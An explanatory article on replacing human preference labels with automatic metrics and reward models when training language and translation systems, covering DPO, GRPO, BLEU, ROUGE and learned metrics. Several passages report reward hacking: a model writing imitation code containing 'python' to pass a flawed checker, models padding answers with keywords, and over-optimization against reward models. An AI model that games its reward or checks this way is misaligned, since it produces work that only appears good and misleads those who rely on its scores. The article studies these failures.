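# Automatic metrics in place of human preference labels in training and evaluation

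## How an automatic score can stand in for a human preference

An automatic metric is a procedure that scores an AI system's output without human input at the time of scoring. Developers of language models, translation software and self-driving cars use metrics instead of asking people which of two outputs is better. A training run can require 100,000 or more of these comparisons, and each one takes a person time. A radiologist comparing two reports, for example, has to read both. A metric produces a score almost at once and for very little money. But it measures a substitute for quality, such as how many words an answer shares with a reference answer or whether a simulated car hit anything.

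### Preference labels and their two uses

A preference label records which of two outputs for the same input someone judged better. Chatbot Arena is a public website that collects these labels. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed language models, and then picks one, calls it a draw or rejects both. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) points out that the site identifies the models only afterwards, so their reputation cannot sway the choice. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the paper that presented the site, describes a dataset of 100,000 votes.

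Labels like these serve to rank systems and to train them. Both uses usually rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons, which Arena's *FAQ* names as the basis of its leaderboard:

P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here x is the input, y₁ and y₂ are the two outputs, and r(x, y) is a quality score for output y. The logistic function σ turns the difference in quality into a probability. Equal quality gives 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73 and a lead of 2 gives 0.88. Only differences count, so adding 10 to every r leaves the probabilities the same. For a leaderboard, each system gets a single score r, and a program looks for the scores that make the recorded votes most probable.

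In training, the older method is to fit a neural network to the labels so that it predicts r for any output. This network is a reward model, and a second stage of training then pushes the language model towards outputs that the reward model scores highly. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a shortcut, DPO, that needs no separate reward model. It adjusts the language model to make this quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

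L = −E [ log σ( β log( π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x) ) − β log( π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x) ) ) ]

The chosen output y⁺ and the rejected output y⁻ form a preference pair. π(y|x) is the probability that the model being trained gives to output y for input x, and π₀(y|x) is the probability from a frozen copy made before training. This copy is called the reference model, but is unrelated to reference answers. The positive constant β sets how strongly the method keeps the model close to its starting point, and E is the average over all pairs.

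Each ratio measures how much more probable an output has become since training began. At the first step both ratios are 1, the difference is 0 and the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. The loss falls as the chosen output gains probability relative to the rejected one. A pair contributes most to each update when the model orders it wrongly, and little once the model orders it correctly by a wide margin.

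The loss uses two outputs and their order, regardless of who ranked them, so a metric can replace the annotator without any change to the method.

### Making pairs out of scores

Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, describe the usual way to build such pairs. With a provision for ties added, it runs as follows:

1. Sample several outputs from the model for one input. Five is a common number.
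2. Score each output.
3. Mark the output with the highest score as chosen and the one with the lowest as rejected.
4. If the highest and lowest scores are equal, drop the input, because there is no order to learn from.
5. Repeat for all inputs, then train on the pairs with DPO.

Suppose the task is to summarize a notice about a bridge closure in one sentence, and a metric scores four sampled summaries between 0 and 1. The numbers are invented.

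| Output | Summary | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | The Mill Street bridge closes on Monday for three weeks, and buses will use Station Road. | 0.82 |
| B | The Mill Street bridge closes on Monday for three weeks. | 0.61 |
| C | A bridge will close for repairs, and buses will take another route. | 0.61 |
| D | The city is planning roadworks. | 0.34 |

A becomes the chosen output and D the rejected one. The recipe keeps only this pair out of the six that four outputs can make. B and C could not serve as a preference pair because their scores are equal, even though a reader would probably prefer B. DPO also does not use the size of the gap between A and D, so it treats their difference of 0.48 exactly as it would treat a difference of 0.02.

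Pairs with a small gap in score are worse for training. Xiao and colleagues drew 200 outputs per prompt and trained a version of Meta's Llama 3 on pairs from different points of the score distribution. Pairing outputs one and two standard deviations above the mean gave a length-corrected win rate of 34.6% on a standard test of instruction following, while pairing outputs two standard deviations above and two below gave 48.2%. But going to the extremes did not help, as results fluctuated or got worse when they paired the best output with the worst and raised the number of samples from 5 towards 200. To fix this, they took the best of all the samples as chosen and the worst of only five as rejected.

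A developer can also skip the pairs and use the score itself as the reward in reinforcement learning, which trains the model to make high-scoring outputs more probable. The usual objective is the average score minus a penalty for moving away from π₀. One widely used algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), weights each output by subtracting the mean score of all the outputs for the same input, then dividing by their standard deviation. For the four summaries, the mean is 0.595 and the standard deviation is 0.17, so A gets a weight of +1.32, B and C get +0.09 each, and D gets −1.50. All four outputs now affect training, as do the sizes of the gaps between their scores. If all the scores in a group are equal, every weight is zero and the model still learns nothing from them.

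Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, traces the use of metrics as rewards through translation in 2016, image captioning in 2017 and summarization in 2018. The rewards were scores such as BLEU, which count the words an output shares with a human-written text. Models trained on these scores learned to produce clumsy language that scored well.

### What a metric needs in order to work

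Word-overlap scores need a reference, an answer or outcome that someone treats as correct. Displacement error, the distance between a predicted path and the path a car actually took, needs one too. Reference-free metrics use only the input and output. For example, a model can estimate the quality of a translation from the source text and the translation. Rules and programs, such as a collision check or a suite of software tests, don't compare the output with a reference answer, but a person has to write them. For that reason, Gupta and Joshi (2026) count a test suite as a kind of reference in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty checkers.

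A learned metric is a model trained on past human ratings for one kind of task. It needs those ratings only during training, but some learned metrics also need a reference each time they score something. References generally still help. Gehrmann notes that metrics without them have improved a great deal but still perform worse than metrics that use them.

A metric that compares an output with a reference can be used only once the reference exists. Developers have human translations of the training sentences when they train a translation model, but not of the sentences users will type in later. Similarly, a driving log shows the path a car took only after the drive, while the software had to choose its plan beforehand. Developers can therefore use such metrics to label training pairs and score test sets, but not to choose between two plans on the road or warn a user that the current output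 is bad. Software tests are more flexible because a project's existing tests can run on new code as soon as a person or model has written it.

Reward models also score outputs automatically, but they learn from preference labels and usually cover many tasks, whereas learned metrics are specialized. Judge models are general language models that a developer prompts to grade or compare outputs, with or without a reference. Both can be used for the same purpose as metrics, so they are useful comparisons.

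### Agreement, and the pattern of disagreement

The simplest test of a metric is pairwise agreement, the share of pairs in which the output with the higher score is also the one that a person preferred. Guessing gives 50%. Reward-model researchers call this accuracy. Developers usually estimate it on a fixed benchmark, but *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns that the outputs scored during training come from the current model and may look quite different. A metric can also rank whole systems correctly but agree poorly with people on individual pairs, or the reverse, and DPO depends on the individual pairs.

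Figures of 70 to 80% are common. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, ran an independent reward model over five open DPO datasets and found that in four of them it sided with the recorded preference in only that share of pairs. (Such a figure leaves open which of the two was wrong.)

A metric that agrees with people on 70% of 10,000 pairs of outputs puts the other 3,000 in the wrong order. If people preferred the longer output in exactly half of the 10,000 pairs, random errors would fall about evenly on both halves. But if the errors always favour the longer output, all 3,000 fall on pairs where people preferred the shorter one.

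| | Correct where people preferred the longer output (of 5,000) | Correct where people preferred the shorter output (of 5,000) | Pairs in which the metric picks the longer output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 3,500 | 3,500 | 5,000 |
| Errors always favour length | 5,000 | 2,000 | 8,000 |

Random errors make the labels less reliable, but the labels still favour the better output whether it is longer or shorter, and length predicts nothing. More data makes up for much of the damage. In the case where the errors all favour the longer output, the rule "pick the longer output" matches 80% of the metric's labels, while people's own judgements match only 70%. A model that fits these labels as well as it can will do better by learning length than by learning quality. Doubling the data would not help, because it would also double the number of errors in favour of longer outputs.

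Splitting the pairs by length reveals a length bias that the overall figure of 70% hides. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports agreement separately for pairs where the chosen output is longer and pairs where it is shorter. *One Bias After Another* (2026) made a similar comparison on school mathematics problems. One reward model picked the correct answer over a wrong one 83.7% of the time when the correct answer was wordy, and 49.5% of the time when it was concise. Another had the opposite bias, with 56.2% for wordy correct answers and 81.2% for concise ones, so the direction of the bias can't be assumed without checking.

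Human labels also have systematic errors. In *BA-DPO*, Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) simulated annotators who favoured answers signed with a woman's name, strongly enough to decide roughly seven in ten comparisons between otherwise equal answers. DPO raised the share of answers the model signed with such names from half to 96%. With real annotators, who tended to pick longer answers, DPO lengthened a small model's answers from an average of 289 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 385. The same annotators favoured visible formatting about as strongly, yet training barely changed how often the model used it. A bias in the labels therefore indicates what training may change, but does not reliably predict by how much.

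The best-controlled evidence comes from reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained small models to add and subtract decimals and deliberately introduced errors into the checker that marked their answers. One model reached 85.6% accuracy with an accurate checker, and still reached 82.2% when the checker accepted a random half of all wrong answers. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python", the model reached only 0.6%, because it had learned to write imitation code ending in an arbitrary number. Accuracy could collapse even when the checker's error rate was very low at the start of training.

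This contrast between random and systematic errors has exceptions. Gupta and Joshi report that one model coped well with random errors on 40% of questions, while another collapsed at 30%, the error rate in the example above. When Egashira and colleagues had the checker accept wrong answers whose length fell within a certain range, the main effect was slower training, because the models rarely managed to exploit the flaw. "Longer is better" looks like a much easier rule to learn. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) proves, for a simplified model, that some errors even speed training up. For example, too low a score for a mediocre but very probable output can keep the model from settling on it. Pairwise agreement counts that error the same as one that gives nonsense a high score.

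### Over-optimization

Goodhart's law says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In machine learning, the corresponding problem is over-optimization, which means optimizing a metric past the point where a higher score means better output. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this by using a large reward model in place of a human and training smaller ones on its labels. As they optimized against a small model, the large model's score first rose and then fell. When they drew n outputs and kept the best, the curve was close to d(α − βd), where α and β are fitted constants and d is the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the output probabilities have moved from their starting values. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β). Keeping the best of four outputs corresponds to a d of about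 0.8, and the best of 1,000 to about 2.4.

Random error alone does not easily explain the fall. If a score is true quality plus independent noise, and both follow a normal distribution, then picking higher scores always raises quality on average, though by less than the increase in score. Gao and colleagues conclude that either the noise did not fit these assumptions or something else was at work. An obvious candidate is an error that the model can learn to exploit. DPO has no separate reward model, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that much the same curve fits DPO and related methods.

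Training a reward model on more comparisons lets a policy diverge further from its starting model before quality peaks, but *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) shows that this useful divergence grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

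## Summaries and chat answers scored by word overlap

Word-overlap scores measure wording, but two good answers to the same question can share few words. Researchers found in 2020 that one such score was a poor substitute for human judgement of summaries, but experiments with chat answers in 2025 showed that another came close to a reward model. Much of the difference seems to come from which outputs the researchers compared and where they got their references.

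### BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore

BLEU, a score from 2002 for machine translation, counts n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words:

BLEU = BP × exp( Σₙ wₙ log pₙ ), for n = 1 to 4

BP = 1 if c > r, and exp(1 − r/c) if c ≤ r

Here pₙ is the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in the reference. A repeated n-gram counts only as often as the reference contains it, so writing "bridge bridge bridge" doesn't raise the score if the reference contains "bridge" once. The weights wₙ are normally 1/4 each, which makes the second factor the geometric mean of the four shares. BP is a brevity penalty that depends on the output's length c and the reference's length r. Without it, a fragment copied from the reference would get the maximum score. If there are several references, an n-gram counts when any of them contains it, and r is the reference length closest to c.

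Suppose the reference is "The bridge closes on Monday for three weeks." Ignoring capitals and punctuation, three invented outputs score as follows:

| Output | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | BP | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge closes on Monday. | 5/5 | 4/4 | 3/3 | 2/2 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| The bridge closes on Friday for three weeks. | 7/8 | 5/7 | 3/6 | 1/5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| From Monday, the bridge is shut for three weeks. | 6/9 | 3/8 | 1/7 | 0/6 | 1 | 0 |

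The second output gives the wrong day and still scores 0.50. The third is correct and complete but scores 0 because it shares no four-word sequence with the reference. Programs usually add a small constant to avoid such zeros, but that would not change the order here. A developer who built a preference pair from these scores would mark the incomplete sentence as chosen and the correct paraphrase as rejected.

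ROUGE is a family of scores for summaries that mainly measures what share of the reference's n-grams appear in the output. BERTScore doesn't require exact matches. It uses a language model to turn each word of both texts into a list of numbers that depends on the word's context, then measures how similar the lists are, so "shut" can partly match "closes". *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (2025) notes that BERTScore follows human judgements of long texts more closely than ROUGE does, but that reference-based scores as a group correlate poorly with human preferences on long outputs.

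### Summaries ranked by ROUGE

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI (2020) trained models to summarize Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens. The reference for each post was the summary its author had added. Some models learned by supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which raises the probability of each word of the reference given the words before it. Others learned from a reward model the team had trained on labellers' comparisons.

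The team then measured how often different scores matched a labeller's choice between two summaries. Model sizes in the table are given in parameters, the values that training adjusts.

| Model that wrote both summaries | Another labeller | Reward model (6.7 billion) | ROUGE | Picking the longer summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, 1.3 billion | 68.6% | 70.8% | 57.7% | 54.4% |
| SFT, 6.7 billion | 70.8% | 69.7% | 56.9% | 56.9% |
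| Human feedback, 6.7 billion | 60.4% | 62.3% | 49.9% | 55.8% |

On the larger SFT model's summaries, ROUGE matched labellers' preferences exactly as often as picking the longer summary did. On summaries from the model trained on human feedback, ROUGE did no better than chance. Those pairs were harder to judge, and agreement between labellers fell to about 60%, but the reward model still did better than chance.

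Selecting summaries by ROUGE also gave poor results. Stiennon and colleagues drew up to 2,048 summaries per post from the smaller SFT model, kept the one with the highest score from ROUGE or one of three reward models, and asked labellers to compare it with the reference. With ROUGE, quality peaked after fewer samples and at a much lower level than with any of the reward models, then fell faster.

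Word-overlap scores can differ from human preferences partly because they measure closeness to a reference, so an output can't score higher by being better than the reference. Labellers preferred the summaries of the 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback to the references 61% of the time, against 43% for a supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model ten times as large. Yet the models trained on human feedback had slightly lower ROUGE scores than the SFT models.

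Reference summaries can also be bad. On a standard dataset of news articles, labellers rated the references 5.54 out of 7 on average and the first three sentences of the article 6.23. The researchers looked at 20 cases in which the opening sentences scored at least three points higher than the reference. In 13 of them the reference left out a key point, and in 10 it contained information that was not in the article, probably because news sites had written these texts as highlights to go with a headline, not as summaries. A model with a perfect ROUGE score on this dataset would reproduce those faults.

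### Chat answers ranked by BLEU

In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested word overlap again with much better references. They took 900 prompts from Chatbot Arena, each with two answers and a visitor's vote, after removing ties and very short or long texts. The prompts had no references, so the team generated some with nine language models. A few models refused certain prompts, which left 889.

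| Method | Agreement with the visitor's vote |
|---|---|
| BLEU, one reference from Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model | 60.9% |
| Picking the longer answer | 65.1% |
| BLEU, one reference from Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.5% |
| BLEU, one reference from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o | over 72% |
| BLEU, five references from strong models | 74.2% |
| Reward model with 8 billion parameters | 76.7% |
| Reward model with 27 billion parameters | 77.6% |

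The paper gives 75.6% for the largest reward model in its introduction but 77.6% in its results section. The second figure is more likely to be right because it appears with the other measurements, so BLEU is probably 3.4 points behind rather than 1.4. With 889 pairs, each percentage has a margin of error of about ±3 points.

Length is a better baseline here than chance. Choosing by length requires no reference or model and reaches 65.1% agreement. BLEU with five references from strong models scores about 9 points higher, and the largest reward model scores 12.5 points higher. BLEU also depends on length through its brevity penalty, but Chang and colleagues found that neither the penalty nor the share of matching n-grams achieved high agreement alone.

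References had to be good and of a suitable length. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the highest-ranked reference writer on the Arena leaderboard, but its references were 4.5 times as long as the answers they were used to judge, compared with 1.6 times for Claude. Across reference writers, agreement fell as the difference in length grew (a correlation of −0.78). Most words in a very long reference match neither answer, so they don't help to tell the two apart.

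Word overlap can reflect content when the reference is suitable. One prompt asked for the world population in 2000, in Ukrainian and in English. The answer people preferred also scored higher on BLEU, partly because it shared the figure 6.1 and the two language headings with the reference. Averaging BLEU with a reward model's score gave higher agreement with human preferences than either alone, which suggests the two make different mistakes.

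BLEU reached 74% when ROUGE had reached only 57% because the references were better and probably also because the pairs were easier. An Arena pair comes from two different models, often of unequal quality, whereas Stiennon and colleagues deliberately drew both summaries from the same model. Even the length rule did better on the Arena pairs. Training resembles the harder case, since GRPO and the usual DPO recipe both rank several outputs from one model, so the 74.2% figure may overstate how well BLEU orders outputs during training.

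### Training on BLEU scores

Chang and colleagues tested BLEU as a reward, starting with 50,000 prompts, mostly writing tasks, that already had answers. People had written 45% of the answers, and language models such as ChatGPT had written the rest. The team kept the 5,000 prompts on which the starting model's output had the lowest BLEU scores. They then trained three models with GRPO, sampling eight outputs per prompt and using each output's BLEU score as its reward.

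For comparison, they trained the same models on the same prompts with the 8-billion-parameter reward model, with SFT, and, for the two Qwen models, with a random number as the reward. The table shows average scores on four instruction-following tests, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| Random reward | 35.3 | 25.8 | not tested |
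| SFT, one pass through the data | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| SFT, as many steps as GRPO | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |
| GRPO with the reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| GRPO with BLEU | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |

BLEU improved all three models. It came within 1.3 points of the reward model on the larger Qwen model, fell 2.4 points short on the smaller one, and was slightly ahead on Llama. The random reward did almost nothing for one Qwen model and harmed the other, so the gain did not come from GRPO alone. (In mathematics, random rewards have improved some Qwen models.)

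BLEU compares less favourably with SFT. On Llama, one pass of SFT beat BLEU. On both Qwen models, BLEU beat one pass of SFT but lost to nine passes, which brought SFT to 1,250 steps, the same number as GRPO. Chang and colleagues argue that no strictly fair comparison exists because the two methods work so differently. GRPO has to generate eight outputs for every prompt, but that extra work counts against BLEU, because a developer who has the references can get an equal or better result on these tests by training on them for longer with SFT.

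The choice of training prompts also matters. In a smaller experiment with 1,000 prompts, the larger Qwen model scored 45.3 after training with BLEU on the hardest prompts, 40.7 with random ones and 33.4 with the easiest, which was below the starting model's score. A developer needs references for the whole pool to find the hard prompts.

Two of the paper's co-authors then compared 120 pairs of answers from the larger Qwen model, one trained with BLEU and one with the reward model, without knowing which was which. One co-author rated the BLEU-trained model's answer as good or better in 67.5% of pairs, and the other did so in 52.5%. The second co-author therefore preferred the reward-model-trained answer in 47.5% of pairs, and may have preferred the BLEU-trained answer less often than that, because the 52.5% includes ties. Where both had a clear preference, they agreed only moderately (a Cohen's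 kappa of 0.34, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). These results are decent evidence that the BLEU-trained model had not learned to write nonsense containing the right words, but weak evidence that the two models are equally good. The comparison also did not include SFT.

The team measured factual accuracy with VeriScore, a program that splits an answer into claims and checks each one against web search results. Its score combines the share of claims that are supported with whether the answer contains enough supported claims.

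| Set of questions | SFT | Reward model | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 81.6 | 87.0 | 89.0 |
| AskHistorians | 51.4 | 50.5 | 54.2 |
| FreshQA | 45.0 | 60.7 | 60.5 |

BLEU did best on two sets and tied on the third. The SFT model's low score on FreshQA is partly due to its short answers, since 57.2% of its claims were correct, against 56.0% for the model trained with the reward model. VeriScore also doesn't check whether an answer addresses the question. The result still makes sense, because BLEU gives credit for matching the correct names and dates in a reference, while a reward model has to score them without a source.

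Training also changed the models in ways the references cannot explain. The smaller Qwen model trained on BLEU began 51.6% of its answers with "Certainly!", although fewer than 1% of the references contain the word. When the same starting model was trained with the reward model instead, it began 70.6% of its answers with "Sure!". Chang and colleagues think GRPO amplified a habit left over from the models' original training. A couple of words at the start of a long answer barely affect its BLEU score, so training on BLEU does little to prevent the habit.

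BLEU is up to 48 times faster to compute than the reward model, but using it shortens training only slightly. In *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured 122 seconds per full training step with BLEU and 132 with a reward model, since most of the time goes into other work. The larger saving comes from not having to collect preference labels. Generating references for all 50,000 prompts with several commercial models cost Chang's team about $350.

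### How much of the gain is imitation

SFT and a BLEU reward use the same references. If most of the improvement comes from copying a better writer, the metric adds little as a judge. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) separated the two effects in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*. They first used SFT to train two smaller models on references that DeepSeek-V3, a much stronger model, wrote for 60,000 prompts. They then trained each SFT model further with DPO, building pairs in the usual way from five new outputs per prompt and varying the score used to rank the outputs. The numbers are scores on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, where a judge model compares answers with those of GPT-4.

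| | Llama, AlpacaEval | Llama, Arena-Hard | Qwen, AlpacaEval | Qwen, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 25.0 | 27.1 | 14.4 | 23.4 |
| SFT on the references | 53.9 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 56.5 |
| SFT, then pairs ranked by ROUGE | 56.4 | 52.1 | 50.9 | 67.4 |
| SFT, then pairs ranked by BERTScore | 58.8 | 53.0 | 55.3 | 64.5 |
| SFT, then pairs ranked by a reward model | 73.9 | 58.6 | 66.8 | 72.2 |
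| SFT, then pairs ranked by the model itself, without references | 67.5 | 53.8 | 65.1 | 71.8 |
| SFT, then pairs ranked by the model itself, with references | 73.1 | 58.7 | 70.0 | 74.1 |

The SFT step, which trains by imitation, accounts for more than 90% of the total gain from SFT followed by ROUGE on AlpacaEval, and for 60% to 75% on Arena-Hard. Ranking by overlap added about 10 points on Arena-Hard. But with Llama on AlpacaEval, ROUGE added only 2.5 points to SFT, while the reward model added 20.

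The last row used the same references as the ROUGE row and differed only in the method of comparison. ROUGE counted matching words, while a judge model picked the output that better matched the reference in substance and quality. The references therefore contained a lot of useful information that word overlap did not capture.

*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt et al., 2026) studied a reward that is even closer to imitation. The model first writes out reasoning z for a question x, and the reward is log π(y\*|x, z), the log-probability of then producing the reference y\* word for word. Each training update makes reasoning more likely if it was followed by a high reward, and also directly raises the probability of the reference, as SFT does. On long answers, the second effect dominated. The reasoning of a small Llama model shrank from 134 tokens to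 14, and the model ended up giving the references the same probability as one trained by plain SFT. BLEU is further from imitation because it scores text that the model wrote itself and gives partial credit for different wording.

Studies disagree on how well BLEU works as a training reward. Like Chang and colleagues, Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen models with GRPO and BLEU, using 10,000 prompts with references from GPT-4o-mini. Averaged over five tests, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 23.8 with BLEU, 26.7 with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate the references, and 28.8 with a reward model. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 31.6, 36.3 and 37.3. BLEU was far better than a random reward (11.0 and 12.6) but clearly worse than SFT. One probable reason the results differ is that Jiang's team drew its prompts at random, while Chang's team used the hardest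 ones. In Chang's experiment, that choice added almost 5 points.

*Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) reports a second comparison unfavourable to BLEU, in which a Llama model trained with a reward model beat the published BLEU-trained Llama by roughly 13 points on open-ended tests. This result is harder to interpret because the higher-scoring model was also taught to reason before answering. That and other differences in training may explain part of the gap.

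There is some evidence that training on a reward teaches a model more than copying references does. Jiang and colleagues compared an SFT model with one trained on a reward they built from keywords in the reference and simple style checks. The SFT model's answers shared more words with the references on prompts from the training set but fewer on new prompts, which would be expected if it had partly memorized the references. The reward-trained model also scored higher than an SFT model trained on ten times as much data (31.1 against 30.5 for the smaller Qwen model, 39.8 against 38.5 for the larger one).

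When Jiang and colleagues rewarded only the share of keywords that appeared in the answer, the average fell from 31.1 to 17.8, because the model wrote extremely long answers to fit in more keywords. Their working version also checks the order of the keywords and penalizes repeating them. BLEU has some protection against padding, since every extra word that isn't in the reference lowers the shares pₙ, but a score that only measures how much of the reference an answer covers has none. *RLSR* (2025), which also rewards answers by comparing them with references, subtracts a point for any repeated passage longer than both 100 characters and a tenth of the reference, which suggests repetition was a problem there too.

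Comparison with a reference can at least slow down over-optimization. *Echo-N1* (2025) used a reward model to train a model for empathetic conversation. The trained model began to exploit the reward after about 3,000 samples when the reward was the plain score, and after about 4,000 when it was the estimated probability that the answer beat a fixed, good reference answer.

### Why BLEU does badly on mathematics

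On a larger set of 18,219 Arena votes, Chang and colleagues found that BLEU came closest to the reward models on writing and code, but did poorly on mathematics and reasoning. They say the likely causes are that equivalent expressions can look different, as "x = 1/2" and "x = 0.5" do, and that the program that splits text into words handles equations badly.

BLEU also penalizes errors too little. If a 100-word solution matches the reference except for a wrong number at the end, the shares pₙ are 99/100, 98/99, 97/98 and 96/97, and BLEU is 0.99. A correct solution by another method would score far lower. Counting words is a rough guide to an essay's content because most of the words matter a little, but in a calculation one symbol can decide whether the whole answer is right.

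This weakness comes from word overlap, not from the use of references. When Shi and colleagues gave a judge model the reference, both models improved substantially on tasks including code and mathematics. For problems with a short final answer, a program can check whether the answer is correct.

### Where no good reference exists

Chang's team also trained the larger Qwen model on references from different writers, using the 1,000 hardest prompts. The original mix of human and model answers gave the best result, 45.3. References from o4-mini gave 42.9, those from Claude 42.4, and those from Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model, 41.9. Gemini's references gave only 34.6, about the same as without training. Gemini's answers averaged 670 tokens, while the model in training could write at most 512, so it could not have matched them in length. These results show that a strong model does not always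 write useful references. Agreement with votes did not reliably predict the training result either. The correlation across the five synthetic sources was 0.34, which means little with so few points.

Weak references also hurt methods that use them more cleverly. When Shi and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini instead of DeepSeek-V3 to write the references, their Llama model's final AlpacaEval score dropped from 73.1 to 44.4. Most of that gap was already present after SFT, when the score was 28.7 instead of 53.9. The Arena-Hard score barely changed, from 58.7 to 58.3.

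References borrowed from a better model work best for a model that is still catching up to it. The developer of the strongest model has to pay people to write references or do without them. *Compute as Teacher* (2025) does without them by combining several of the model's own answers into a substitute reference. It derives a list of yes-or-no criteria from that reference and rewards each answer by the share of criteria that a judge model marks as met. An answer can then meet the criterion "recommends lifestyle changes" in any wording. But the judge model's decisions replace the word count, so the rewards depend on that model as well as on the quality of the substitute reference.

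The main safety concern is that a model trained this way learns the reference writer's faults along with its strengths. If the references contain a false claim or help with a dangerous request, an answer that does the same scores higher, and no person compares the two. The published agreement figures don't cover this risk well. Chang and colleagues dropped every prompt that any reference writer had refused, so their 74.2% agreement figure leaves out some requests where the right answer may be to decline.

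## Translations ranked by learned quality metrics

*Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) describes how Google tried to improve its English-French translation models by training them on a word-overlap score. The models first learned from 36 million sentence pairs. Google then trained them with reinforcement learning, using a score called GLEU as the reward. It chose GLEU over the similar BLEU score because BLEU suits whole test sets better than single sentences. GLEU compares the runs of one to four words in the output and the reference translation. It calculates what share of each text's runs also occurs in the other and uses the smaller share.

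Raters fluent in both languages then scored translations of 500 sentences on a scale from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect). Each neural system in the table combines eight models, and BLEU is on a scale of 0 to 100.

| System | BLEU | Human rating |
|---|---|---|
| Older phrase-based system | 37.0 | 3.87 |
| Neural models before reinforcement learning | 40.35 | 4.46 |
| Neural models after reinforcement learning | 41.16 | 4.44 |
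| Human translators | | 4.82 |

The extra training raised BLEU by 0.81 points but did not change the human rating. The paper suggests that 500 sentences may be too few, that the gain in BLEU may be too small for people to notice, or that BLEU may differ from what people value. BLEU and the ratings both rose in the much larger step from the phrase-based system to the neural one. At the rate of that step, 0.81 BLEU points would correspond to about 0.14 rating points, which is hard to detect. The reward may therefore still have been useful, but Google left it out of its later tests on production data.

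Five years later, *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics* (2021) repeated the idea with BLEURT, a metric trained on human ratings. On Japanese to English, training on BLEURT raised the BLEURT score from 0.154 to 0.202 but lowered BLEU from 28.8 to 20.8. Crowd workers who compared translations from Japanese, German and Russian still judged that the BLEURT-trained models left out less of the meaning. Accuracy improved unevenly, and fluency did not improve significantly.

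### Training a learned metric

Most of the human ratings come from WMT, the Conference on Machine Translation, which runs a yearly competition between translation systems. There are two kinds of rating. In a direct assessment, a rater gives a translation a score from 0 to 100. In MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics), professional translators mark each error and its severity, and the errors add up to a penalty. In a common version, a minor error adds 1 point, a major one 5 and a critical one 10, up to a maximum of 25. A translation with one major and two minor errors has a penalty of 7.

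Direct assessments cover nearly 50 language pairs but are noisy, because many raters are not experts and they use the scale differently. MQM ratings are more reliable, but they take so long to make that they exist for only a few pairs.

Rei, Stewart and colleagues (2020), in *COMET*, presented the metric that many later ones build on. According to *Unbabel's Participation in the WMT20 Metrics Shared Task* (2020), a multilingual language model turns the source text, the translation and the reference into lists of numbers, and a second network predicts a quality score from them. Training makes this quantity as small as possible, averaged over all rated translations:

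L = ( M(source, translation, reference) − h )²

M is the metric's score and h is the human rating. *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* (2024) explains that the reference-free version, CometKiwi, leaves the reference out of the input.

*xCOMET* (Guerreiro, Rei and colleagues, 2023) trained a model to mark the errors in a translation as well as score it. The model learned first from about a million direct assessments and then from 176,000 MQM annotations. When a reference is available, xCOMET scores the translation against the source, against the reference and against both together. The final score is a weighted average of those three scores and a fourth calculated from the marked errors. The penalty of 7 above would give a fourth score of (25 − 7)/25, or 0.72, where 1 is perfect.

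MetricX, from Google, predicts the penalty itself, so a lower score is better. In *MetricX-24* (2024), Juraska, Deutsch and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter model on direct assessments and then on a mixture of both kinds of rating. *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (2025) keeps the mixture but starts from Google's newer Gemma model.

| Metric | Source text | Reference |
|---|---|---|
| BLEURT | not used | required |
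| COMET | required | required |
| CometKiwi | required | not used |
| xCOMET | optional | optional |
| MetricX-24 | optional | optional |

With the metrics that work without a reference, a developer can build training pairs from ordinary text in one language.

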